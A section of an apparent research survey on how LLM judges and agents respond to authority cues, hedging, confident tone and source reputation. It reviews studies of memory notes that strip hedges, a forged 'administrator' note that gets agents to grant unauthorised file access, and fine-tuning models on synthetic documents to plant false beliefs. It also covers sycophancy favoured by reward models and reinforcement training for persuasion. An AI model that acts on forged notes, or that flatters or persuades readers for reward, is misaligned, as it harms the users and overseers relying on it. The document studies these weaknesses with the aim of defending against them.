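A citation is also a claim to authority, and a judge can at least try to check it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which includes authority among twelve biases, reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are still highly susceptible to several of them. Newer judges have improved in some ways. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared two LLM judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also tested Jev and seven other typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text.

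Each judge compared two answers to a question, one of which was better. To test the effect of claimed authority, Lukassen and colleagues added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to one of the answers for 150 questions. They sent the original prompts twice so they could subtract the verdict changes caused only by a judge's inconsistency.

Earlier tests mostly added a citation to the worse answer, which misleads only judges that trust citations. Lukassen and colleagues also added one to the better answer, which can mislead judges that distrust citations, and found that this biased both the 2026 LLM judges and the typed decision models. The newer LLM judges reacted to authority at least as strongly as the older ones, although they had almost stopped favouring answers because of their position.

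The typed decision models marked down answers that had a citation. The median model's accuracy was 66% without a citation, 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and 41% when it was on the better one. The models were responding to the citation rather than to the quality of the answers, so the rise to 81% doesn't reflect better judgement. A test that put citations only on the worse answers would have made them seem to improve the models' judgement.

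The judges may have been right to mark down cited answers. The citations were invented and some were implausible, so a judge that recognised a fake had a reason to trust the answer less. A judge that marked down every citation, real or fake, would be penalising in the sense used earlier. Repeating the test with real sources would show which the judges were doing.

A cruder appeal, the sentence "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better", biased five of the eight typed decision models but none of the 2026 LLM judges. Qwen3.8-27B, one of those judges, changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. Two typed decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 more, so a model can become more susceptible to a cue when developers adapt it to a new task.

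### Penalties for hedging

A judge that marks down hedged answers penalizes speakers for admitting doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had Llama 3 70B compare answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4o's share of favourable verdicts fell from 58.6% when neither model hedged to 22.8% when the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's answers.

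"Probably Canberra" is a weaker claim than "Canberra", so the paper isn't quite right to treat hedges as leaving an answer's content unchanged. A judge that knows the correct answer can fairly prefer a right answer without a needless hedge, and it should prefer a hedged wrong answer to an unhedged one.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, shows how these two effects balance. The penalty for an answer is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. One always claims certainty, and the other always says 70%. Their average penalties are

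$$0.7\,(1-1)^2+0.3\,(1-0)^2=0.30$$

$$0.7\,(0.7-1)^2+0.3\,(0.7-0)^2=0.21$$

The model that expresses uncertainty is the better forecaster, but a judge that always penalizes hedging would rank it lower. Any model trained on that judge's verdicts would also be penalized for expressing uncertainty honestly.

Job candidates can also lose out when models favor a confident tone. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had models assess job interviews with the same technical content in either a hedged or a confident style. Llama 70B credited the candidate with at least a basic understanding in 2 of 11 hedged interviews and 7 of 11 confident ones. With so few interviews, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the result needs a larger test. If the gap is real, a candidate who habitually says "I think" would lose credit for knowledge they showed in the interview.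 The employer might never find out why, since LLM judges rarely mention the labels and cues that sway them.

### What an informant's record is worth

A judge needs tone and titles much less when it can see how often a speaker has been right. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* gave six models a log of twenty river forecasts from each of two informants, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other 10. Someone who starts with no idea of an informant's accuracy should now estimate it at 19/22, or 86%, for the better informant and 11/22, or 50%, for the other, using the same calculation that turned one positive verdict into a best guess of two thirds. If the river is as likely to rise as not, the judge's belief in a new forecast should therefore be about 36 percentage points higher when it comes from the better informant.

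The actual differences ranged from 15.5 points for Llama to 41.1 for Qwen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the calculated figure, at 37.8 points. GPT-5's difference was 19.3 points, which means it gave the record only about half the weight it should have.

The informants also endorsed explanations of village events, such as that a recurring fever came from conditions in the goat pens. On these questions, crediting a spirit instead of a measuring post reduced the better informant's influence by about 5 to 18 points across the six models. Some loss is justified here, because careful measurement suggests a skill that may carry over to questions about goat pens, and advice from a spirit doesn't. A long enough record would make the method irrelevant only for judging another river forecast.

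The models responded less sensibly to claimed roles when there was no record. The same paper attributed vague, deliberately meaningless statements to a scientist or to a spiritual leader. People had rated the scientist's version more credible, by 4.34 to 3.69 on a seven-point scale. The models mostly preferred the spiritual leader for New Age wording and the scientist for physics vocabulary, so they seem to have rewarded a match between speaker and style. Neither role gives a speaker special knowledge of a meaningless statement, though the comparison used only two statements of each kind.

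### How hedges disappear from memory

All of these judgements assume that the reader can see what the speaker said. Many AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) instead read short notes that a memory system has condensed from old conversations. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that two such systems, mem0 and LangMem, turned casual or hedged remarks into flat statements of fact.

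The same thing could happen in the warehouse case. Suppose a caller tells an assistant, "Someone said the lights may have flickered." If a first-hand report has a likelihood ratio of 3, this second-hand one might have a ratio of 1.5, which would raise the probability of a wiring fire from 0.20 to 0.27. A memory system might store the report as "The lights flickered before the fire." An agent that later reads the note would apply a ratio of 3 and raise the probability to 0.43 instead. The hedge was probative, and the agent can't recover it by reasoning about the note.

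Kwon tested the consequences with an agent that decided whether to grant an employee named Alice access to files. Alice was entitled only to view files, but a note in the prompt called her an administrator. When the note stated this flatly, all five models granted 81% of the requests, essentially every one that a real administrator could have made. When the note said "probably", the two Claude models granted none, Llama granted 24%, and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen granted 40%.

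Phrasing a claim as hearsay gave much less protection. "Alice is reportedly an admin" worked as well as the flat statement on four of the five models. In EoBench, too, models did not reliably discount "I've heard that". But Kwon found that GPT-5.4 granted only 5% of requests after hearsay, so trusting hearsay may be a weakness of less capable models.

A forged note that cited the "system of record" gained as much access as a flat statement without a source. Kwon concludes that the models respond to confidence and not to sources. The result can't fully support that, because the unsupported statement was already enough to unlock nearly everything an administrator could do, so the forged source could add little.

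The same problem can occur without a forged message. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator early in a long conversation. When a later message corrected this, both products updated their notes and the agent made no mistakes. When her role changed without anyone telling the system, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. These figures come from only 16 requests per product, and Kwon wrote the conversations, so they don't show how often this happens in real use.

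Adding the label "unverified" to a confident note helped some models and not others. Telling the models to distrust the note stopped the wrong grants, but they then referred every decision to a human, even when the note was correct. Kwon had more success by changing how the system writes its notes. Telling it to keep the speaker's hedges cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%. Notes of confident statements stayed the same, so the agent could still act on them.

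Keeping the hedge doesn't help when the original speaker was confident and wrong. For that case, Kwon gave three models a staff directory alongside the false note. All three followed the directory, refusing the requests Alice wasn't entitled to make and granting the legitimate ones. The directory was always correct in this test, but an out-of-date one would have been as misleading as the note.

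## Where the sensitivity comes from

The weight a language model gives to citations or tidy lists must come from its training or its design, since nobody programs it in directly. A common explanation is that models imitate the text they learn from, which *CogBias* (2026) describes as full of people's reasoning errors. A model might give weight to a speaker's confidence because people do so in many passages of its training text.

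A model could also learn this trust from pretraining text in which detailed reports really are more accurate. Suppose fire reports on the web were accurate 80% of the time when they named a street and a time, and 60% of the time when they didn't. A model that learned this pattern would be right to trust detail in similar reports, but wrong to do so once people began inventing such details.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey, also blame architecture and training on the preferences of people who are themselves biased. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which may give some positions in a text more influence than others, whatever the text is about. Instruction tuning is a further candidate. Each source predicts something different:

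| Possible source | What we should see if it is responsible |
|---|---|
| Imitation of human reasoning | The model errs in the same direction as people, even before any tuning |
| Inference from cues that went with truth | The model's trust grows with how well the cue predicted truth in training |
| Instruction tuning | The effect is weak before tuning and strong after it |
| Preference data | Reward models favour features that were common in preferred answers, and do so less when the data change |
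| Architecture | Models of the same design share the effect, whatever their training text |

Some results suggest that imitation is not the full explanation. The typed decision models gave lower scores to answers with citations, and GPT-5.2 gave more to statistical victims than to an identified one, although later training may have reversed what those models first learned. Architecture could explain why judges favour an answer because of its position, but it doesn't explain well the effect of a photo or a confident tone, which can appear anywhere in a prompt.

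### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, which is any further training of a pretrained model. They used two models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues made two versions of each model, one tuned on Tulu-2 and one on Flan, a design they call cross-tuning. If the biases come from the fine-tuning data, the two models tuned on Flan should have similar biases, whereas if they come from pretraining, the two versions of OLMo should.

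They measured 32 biases with matched prompts. To test anchoring, for example, one prompt asked what share of a company's testing equipment to allocate to a new testing protocol, and the other first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. Each bias received a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model erred as people do.

Training also involves chance, because a random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of some weights. Itzhak and colleagues repeated every combination with three seeds. On average, bias scores varied only a little more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test, but some varied a lot. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, so a single training run could have shown a bias in either direction. Averages over the three seeds were more stable, and correlated with the scores of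 the developers' own tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

The researchers then treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and used the silhouette score to measure how well different groupings separated the models. The score is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 when groups overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other teams showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining shapes a model's biases more than fine-tuning does.

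The comparison supports that ranking, but 0.104 is a low score. Models with different pretraining were on average only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of the architecture. This is less of a problem for the Llama 2 and Mistral result, because those two models have similar architectures.

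Most of the 32 biases, such as loss aversion and the planning fallacy, have little to do with how someone presents evidence. None of the tests used an irrelevant photo, a confident tone, smoother wording or an added detail. The closest were framing (answering differently when the same facts are worded differently), the halo effect (letting one good trait colour the whole judgement), the bandwagon effect (believing what others believe) and the availability heuristic (judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind). Their average scores were:

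| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Halo | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Bandwagon | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Availability | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Only sensitivity to framing clearly follows the pretrained model, and even that result is fragile. The developers' own version of T5, which they tuned more fully and on far more of Flan, scored 0.44 for framing, while the developers' version of OLMo scored 0.35. The amount or method of tuning therefore seems to matter too.

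### Before and after tuning

Cross-tuning compares one instruction dataset with another, so it doesn't show how tuning changes an untuned model. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared untuned and tuned models from five families with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and counted a flip when a model that had answered the plain question correctly switched to the answer the cue favoured. Two of the seven cues are close to vivid but non-probative evidence: a true but irrelevant fact that pointed towards a wrong answer, and a plausible argument that didn't address the question.

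In four of the five families, the untuned model rarely flipped. Llama 3.1 flipped 11 times before tuning and about 5,950 times after. Some of this gap may arise because untuned models answer fewer of the plain questions correctly and so have fewer chances to flip. But Gupta and colleagues also report that, for OLMo 2, the share of known answers that flipped rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The rise came before any training on preferences, at least in this family.

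Qwen2.5 was the exception, with 5,580 flips before tuning and about 3,680 after. Its developers had used tuned models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, so Qwen2.5 may have picked up the behavior of tuned models during pretraining. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this explanation.

Tuning may have taught the models to assume that whatever a user includes in a message is probably there for a purpose. This reasonable assumption serves users well unless someone adds an irrelevant fact. Gupta and colleagues can't rule out such a general change in how models use context, but they show that one general habit isn't enough to explain the flips, because different cues left different traces in the models' internal activity. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer from the model both push it towards a particular option, yet their traces differed in every model family. Finding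 where one cue's influence comes from therefore doesn't settle where another's comes from.

The models had to answer with a single letter, so the results may not carry over to models that reason first. Tuning also doesn't make models more sensitive to every cue. In EoBench, tuned models generally accepted no more falsehoods than untuned ones, and *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work finding that intuitive biases in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

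The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Itzhak and colleagues tested whether models judge a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is. Before tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to 0 (0.04 and −0.03). After their developers tuned them, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, OLMo stayed negative at −0.23 and T5 stayed slightly positive at 0.08. Pretraining may therefore determine the direction of the bias that tuning brings out.

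### Surface features in preference data

Preference data have the clearest link to particular features of presentation. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature, then rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration. Both versions were therefore rewrites, so any accidental effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people, four reward models and three LLM judges compared the versions of each answer.

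On average, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for random choices. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The gap was smallest for lists, which people and reward models favored about equally. The LLM judges preferred the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

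All four reward models had trained on the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from it. When only one of the two answers used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

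It may seem odd that a slight tilt in the data could produce a strong preference, but the usual way of training reward models makes this likely. The model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If two answers differed only in that one had a list, a rate of 65.5% would correspond to a score gap of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. The gap for jargon would be only 0.18. But the model always chooses the answer with the higher score, so even a gap of 0.18 would make it choose jargon every time when the answers are otherwise equal. A language model trained to raise its score would also gain a little from each extra piece of jargon.

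Real answers differ in many ways at once, so this calculation shows only how the preference could arise. Bharadwaj and colleagues went further by changing the training data. They found pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and rewrote the rejected answer so that only it had the feature. They then continued training the reward models on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

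The average gap between how often the reward models and people favoured the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' overall rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

This is a causal test because the researchers changed the data and the models' reliance on the features changed with it. It shows that preference data can control the reliance, but not that the original imbalance created all of it. Further training might also suppress a bias toward jargon that the reward model inherited from the language model it started as. Settling this would require training two reward models from the same starting point, one on the original data and one on data in which responses with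 each feature win half the time.

These experiments also measure which answer people like, not which is correct. A reward model that learns to score lists higher will therefore mislead a developer only if the developer treats its score as a measure of correctness.

### Learning which text to trust

If models infer what to trust from cues that accompanied true statements, it should be possible to teach them a new cue. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) did this with meaningless labels in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions of who each alias was. Every definition carried one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always matched the answers, so an alias defined as Cleopatra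 would be a queen in the answers. Definitions with the second string never matched, so an alias defined as Socrates might have lived in the UK according to the answers.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions, so the string was the only clue to which definitions to believe. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it couldn't have come from pretraining because the strings had no prior meaning.

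The model also relied more on the strings when they were more reliable, as the inference account predicts. It ignored strings that predicted nothing, but when the strings were right 95% of the time, it relied on them more than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. Relying on a cue that is usually right is sensible, but it could cause the errors described in earlier sections when the cue outweighs direct evidence, as it did here.

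The effect was stronger in larger models and also appeared in a network trained from scratch and in an image classifier. One possible explanation is that the first round of training leaves the model in a state where learning a reliable-looking definition also improves its answers to related questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found some support for this in the model's training updates, but they don't consider the matter settled. They also couldn't explain why, on one test, the model learned even more from definitions with a string it had never seen.

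The experiment concerns what a model learns in training, not how it reads a user's message. It used artificial data, and a later test with more realistic documents mostly failed to find the effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, by training it on 40,000 invented documents for each fact. In different versions, the documents cited well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none. The model believed the facts equally in every version. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Belief depended more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the fact directly.

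Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief only in the most implausible claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. When asked, models could easily tell from the notice that the documents were untrustworthy, but they didn't seem to use that ability while learning from the documents.

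These results don't refute the earlier experiment. Within each version, all the documents about a fact looked equally credible, so the model never had to choose between a reputable source and a dubious one. A closer test would give it conflicting claims from both, in equal numbers.

Models appear to have learned which news outlets to trust. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) gave vision-language models news articles with good or poor sourcing under the names of more and less credible outlets. A ratio comparing the outlet's influence with the content's was 1.79, and it fell to 0.05 when the prompt told the models to weigh only the evidence in the article. The models can only have learned the outlets' reputations in training, but they could have learned them either from the outlets' records of accuracy or from what people write about the outlets. Some trust in a careful outlet is justified, so a lower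 ratio isn't necessarily better.

### False posts and the words they use

Training on real misinformation provides more evidence about how wording affects what a model learns. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police said that 183 people had faced legal action over fire-related offences, but that only 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. They then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

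Copies trained on the false posts reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Most of the prompts that produced the claim did not mention arson. The copies repeated the general claim more often than its exact figure. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, while others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests.

To separate the number from the story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that combined either count with either wording, and collected 12 answers for each combination:

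| Training passages | Answers that report arson arrests |
|---|---|
| 24 people, charges | 0% |
| 183 people, charges | 0% |
| 24 people, arrests for arson | 58.3% |
| 183 people, arrests for arson | 66.7% |

The false arrest claim came from the wording, not the inflated number. The models learned the number separately and repeated it in 41.7% of their answers after reading the "183 people, charges" passages. Models that had read about arrests never correctly described the 24 people as facing charges, while those that had read about charges did so in at least half of their answers.

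This effect came from the models learning content, not from vivid style, because "arrests for arson" is a different claim from "charges over alleged deliberately lit fires". A test of vividness would have to describe the same arrests in both dull and striking language. The experiment also covered only one story and one model.

A model can also repeat a claim without relying on it. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught eight models false capitals, such as Berlin for France. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers also used a game to infer the models' choice of capital from yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. There, false choices were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than after training on true statements. Anyone who traces a cue back to training should therefore test how the model uses the claim as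 well as whether it can repeat it.

### Which origins are known

The evidence that reward models' preferences come from their training data is strongest for jargon and vagueness, because new preference data sharply reduced the preference for both. The evidence is weaker for length, where the new data reduced disagreement with people by only 3.4 points. The preference for lists matches an imbalance in the data, but people also prefer lists.

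In four of the five model families that Gupta and colleagues tested, susceptibility to irrelevant facts and arguments appears mainly after tuning. Nobody has identified which examples in the tuning data are responsible. Models' trust in news outlets must also come from training, but how training produces it is unknown.

There are only plausible guesses about where sensitivity to photos, vivid stories, familiar phrasing, confident tone and plausible explanations comes from. Pretraining makes some phrasing familiar, but that doesn't explain why a judge would treat familiarity as a sign of quality. Sensitivity to confident tone may be the easiest to trace, by adapting the experiment with random strings. Researchers could train one copy of a small model on text in which confident statements are usually true, and another on text in which they are usually false. If adding "definitely" to a claim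 in a prompt then made the first copy more likely to accept the claim and the second less likely, the copies would have learned how to weigh the word from how well it predicted the truth. If it made both equally more likely to accept the claim, the effect would have to come from something else.

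## The argument for discounting, premise by premise

The case for making models discount these cues has four steps:

1. Belief should move only as far as the likelihood ratio of the evidence warrants.
2. Once a reader has the content of a message, cues such as photos, confident wording and smooth phrasing have a likelihood ratio of 1.
3. Models' beliefs move in response to these cues anyway.
4. Developers should therefore make models discount them.

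The argument works only when the second and third steps hold for the same cue in the same setting. A model is right to give weight to a witness's confidence if that confidence is informative, and an uninformative photo does no harm if the model already disregards it.

### Belief and the likelihood ratio

The first premise follows from Bayes' rule, and the Brier score gives a second reason to accept it. If the probability of a claim is p and a model states q, its expected penalty is

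$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. In the warehouse case, a reader who ends at 0.60 because of the summer photo, when the evidence warrants 0.43, adds about 0.03 to an unavoidable penalty of 0.24. Moving further than the evidence warrants reduces accuracy on average, even if the claim happens to be true.

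The premise covers only belief, and a vivid story can rightly change what someone does without changing any probability. Suppose a warehouse owner faces a one in a thousand chance of a wiring fire each year, and a $500 inspection would prevent it. The owner thinks a fire would cost $200,000, so the expected loss is $200 and the inspection isn't worth the money. The owner then reads a long article about another owner's fire and realizes that months of closure and lost customers would bring the cost to $1 million. The expected loss is now $1,000, so the owner should pay for the inspection, although a fire is no more likely than before. A model that recommends the inspection after reading the article has made no error unless it also raised its estimate of the chance of a fire.

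A cue with a likelihood ratio of 1 can also help a reader who hasn't yet worked out what the other evidence implies. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would see every implication at once, but people and models don't. Suppose a report mentions that nobody has rewired the warehouse since 1968, and the reader passes over the date. A photo of the old brick building then prompts the reader to return to the text and notice how old the wiring must be. The reader's belief in a wiring fire should now rise, and the text fully justifies the increase. A tester who saw only the shift would count it as an error. To check, the tester could have the model list what the text implies before it sees the photo. If the photo then has no effect, the earlier shift came only from reading the text more carefully.

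### Do the cues have a ratio of 1?

The second premise is harder to defend because it assumes that the reader has fully assessed the content. Once a computer has checked a proof, the author's confidence adds no further evidence that the proof is correct, but very few messages come with anything like a checked proof.

Many cues correlate with truth. Reber and Unkelbach's defence of fluency relies on true statements recurring more often than false ones. People are often more confident when they are right, and a detail that outsiders wouldn't know suggests that a witness was there. A reader who can't check a message may have little else to go on. A model that compares two accounts of a drug interaction may draw on a great deal of pharmacology but have no access to the patient or the laboratory data. It is in much the same position as a juror who hears two expert witnesses, and it would be foolish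 to ignore that one of them hedged on the central point.

Discarding a cue also conflicts with the principle of total evidence, which holds that a belief should rest on everything the believer knows. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this for decisions. Let u(a) be the value of taking action a, and let e be a piece of evidence that costs nothing to look at. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e]\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

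The left side is the average outcome of looking at the evidence and then choosing the best action. The right side is the average outcome of choosing without looking. Someone who looks can always take the action they would have taken anyway, so looking can't lower the average, and it raises the average if some possible finding would make a different action better.

Good's proof assumes that whoever looks at the evidence then updates correctly. An example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a judge reads equal numbers of true and false claims. Speakers state 80% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones confidently, and hedge the rest. Confidence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.60, or 1.33, and a hedge has a ratio of 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. The hedge is the stronger evidence of the two. A judge that uses both ratios correctly should go from 0.50 to 0.57 after confident wording and to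 0.33 after a hedge. The table compares this judge with three others:

| Judge | Belief after confident wording | Belief after a hedge | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct ratios | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.238 |
| Ignores the wording | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Overreads the wording | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.250 |
| Overreads it badly | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.280 |

Because the cue is weak, using it perfectly lowers the penalty by only 0.012. A judge that moves to 0.70 and 0.30 loses that entire gain. One that moves further would do better to ignore the wording, and this includes the last judge, which treats confident wording as if its ratio were 4. Good's principle is therefore a sound objection to discarding cues only if the judge can weigh them roughly correctly.

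A cue may also correlate with truth and still add nothing for a reader who has assessed the content. Suppose that of 1,000 answers, half contain a sound argument and are right 90% of the time, and half contain a flawed argument and are right 30% of the time. Headings appear in 80% of the answers with sound arguments and 40% of those with flawed ones, whether or not the answer is right. Headings then appear in 420 of the 600 right answers and 180 of the 400 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.56. Once the reader knows whether the argument is sound, the ratio is 1.

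A judge that can't follow the arguments should apply the full ratio of 1.56, which raises its confidence that an answer is right from 60% to 70% when it sees headings. If a judge recognises that the argument is sound, it should already be at 90%. Headings shouldn't raise that further, because among answers with sound arguments they are equally common on right and wrong ones. If this judge also multiplies its odds by 1.56, it counts the same evidence twice and ends at 93%.

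So the second premise is false as a general statement, but it becomes more accurate as a reader gets better at judging content. A strong model that checks a mathematical answer itself learns little from the answer's layout or tone, but it may still need to consider tone when a stranger reports something that only the stranger saw.

### When speakers choose the cues

The ratios in the table also hold only if speakers don't adapt to how judges treat confident wording. If confident wording persuades, people with false claims have a reason to adopt it. Once every speaker sounds confident, whether the claim is true or false, the ratio for confident wording falls from 1.33 to 1. If only people with false claims adapt, and they state 95% of those claims confidently, the ratio falls to 0.84, and hedging becomes evidence for a claim, with a ratio of 4.

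Once everyone sounds confident, a judge that ignores the wording has a penalty of 0.250, and one that keeps using the old ratio of 1.33 does only slightly worse, at 0.255. The judge that jumps to 0.80 has a penalty of 0.34. Honest speakers can also no longer use hedges to show which of their claims are less certain. Developers can produce this uniform confidence even when no speaker is dishonest, by training models on the verdicts of judges that mark down hedges.

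Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no money or effort and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can carry some information, but less as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. Suppose a witness knows how strongly the evidence supports a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely, and wants the listener's belief to end up 0.1 higher than the evidence warrants. If the listener believed the witness's figure, the witness would add 0.1 to it. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the witness would add more, and exact figures would soon stop being informative.

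A rough distinction between "weak" and "strong" can survive. The listener takes "weak" to mean 0.15 on average and "strong" to mean 0.65. A witness whose evidence is worth exactly 0.3 wants the listener to believe 0.4, halfway between the two, and so has no preference. Witnesses with weaker evidence prefer to call it weak and those with stronger evidence prefer to call it strong, so nobody gains by switching. If the witness wants the listener to believe at least 0.25 more than the evidence is worth, no message is informative. A salesperson who wants the highest possible belief whatever the facts are has no reason to use "definitely" selectively, so the word should have a likelihood ratio of 1.

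Some cues are difficult or risky to fake. A photo from inside a locked room is hard to get without access, and a speaker with a reputation to protect may lose credibility by being confidently wrong. A language model writing on someone else's behalf faces neither constraint.

Training can also teach models what persuades their readers. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained models to change another model's stance, rewarding each success. Even a 3-billion-parameter model became significantly more persuasive, and the gains carried over to readers it had not trained against. The study examined which information a model revealed, but the same kind of reward would encourage a confident tone if that tone persuaded the reader.

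Disregarding cues would not protect a reader from selective information. Cheng and You base their method on Bayesian persuasion, a theory about a sender who decides in advance how to disclose information and a receiver who understands the sender's motives and updates correctly. Suppose a reader will pay for rewiring if the chance that the wiring caused a fire is at least 50%, and wiring causes 20 fires in 100. A contractor who profits from rewiring offers a test that flags all 20 of these fires and also a quarter of the other 80. Half of the 40 flagged fires started in the wiring, so the reader correctly puts the chance at 50% after each flag and pays for rewiring 40 times. A test that flagged only the wiring fires would have led to 20 payments. The reader makes the extra payments despite reasoning correctly about probability and not being swayed by photos or tone.

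### Weak evidence from a motivated speaker

When a speaker wants to persuade, a listener can learn something from which evidence the speaker chose to present. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, modelled a listener who considers why the speaker chose a particular item. They tested the model with a game called the Stick Contest, in which a judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, have an average length of more than 5 inches. A contestant who can see all five sticks may show the judge one, and gains if the judge decides that the average is more than 5 inches.

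In the model, the chance that the contestant shows stick u depends on how convincing the stick would be to someone who took it at face value:

$$P(u\mid\text{sticks})\propto P_{\text{face value}}(\text{longer}\mid u)^{\beta}$$

The exponent β measures how strongly the judge expects the contestant to favor persuasive sticks. At 0 the contestant picks a stick at random, and at very high values the contestant always shows the longest. A value of about 2.3 best fit people's judgments. At that value, a contestant would be about twice as likely to show a stick that makes a naive judge 80% sure as one that makes the same judge 60% sure.

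Suppose the contestant shows a 6-inch stick. Taken at face value, this slightly favours "longer". If every length is equally likely and the contestant picked the stick at random, the chance that the average exceeds 5 inches is about 58%. But if the contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four are all under 6 inches. The average then exceeds 5 inches only if those four add up to more than 19 inches, which has a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4%.

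Barnett and colleagues ran the game with 723 people. Each person first saw an example set of sticks and guessed which one each contestant would show. Among the 485 who expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence, a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint lowered average belief in the contestant's claim to 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238 stayed at an average of 50.1. The first group moved in the direction the calculation supports, but its average stayed far above 4%.

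The experiment measured people's expectations but didn't manipulate them, so the two groups may have differed in some other way, such as how much effort they made. A rival model, in which people lower their belief in a claim when the evidence falls below some minimum strength, fitted the judgments nearly as well. But the calculation doesn't depend on how people behave. Weak evidence should lower belief when it comes from someone who would have shown stronger evidence if they had it.

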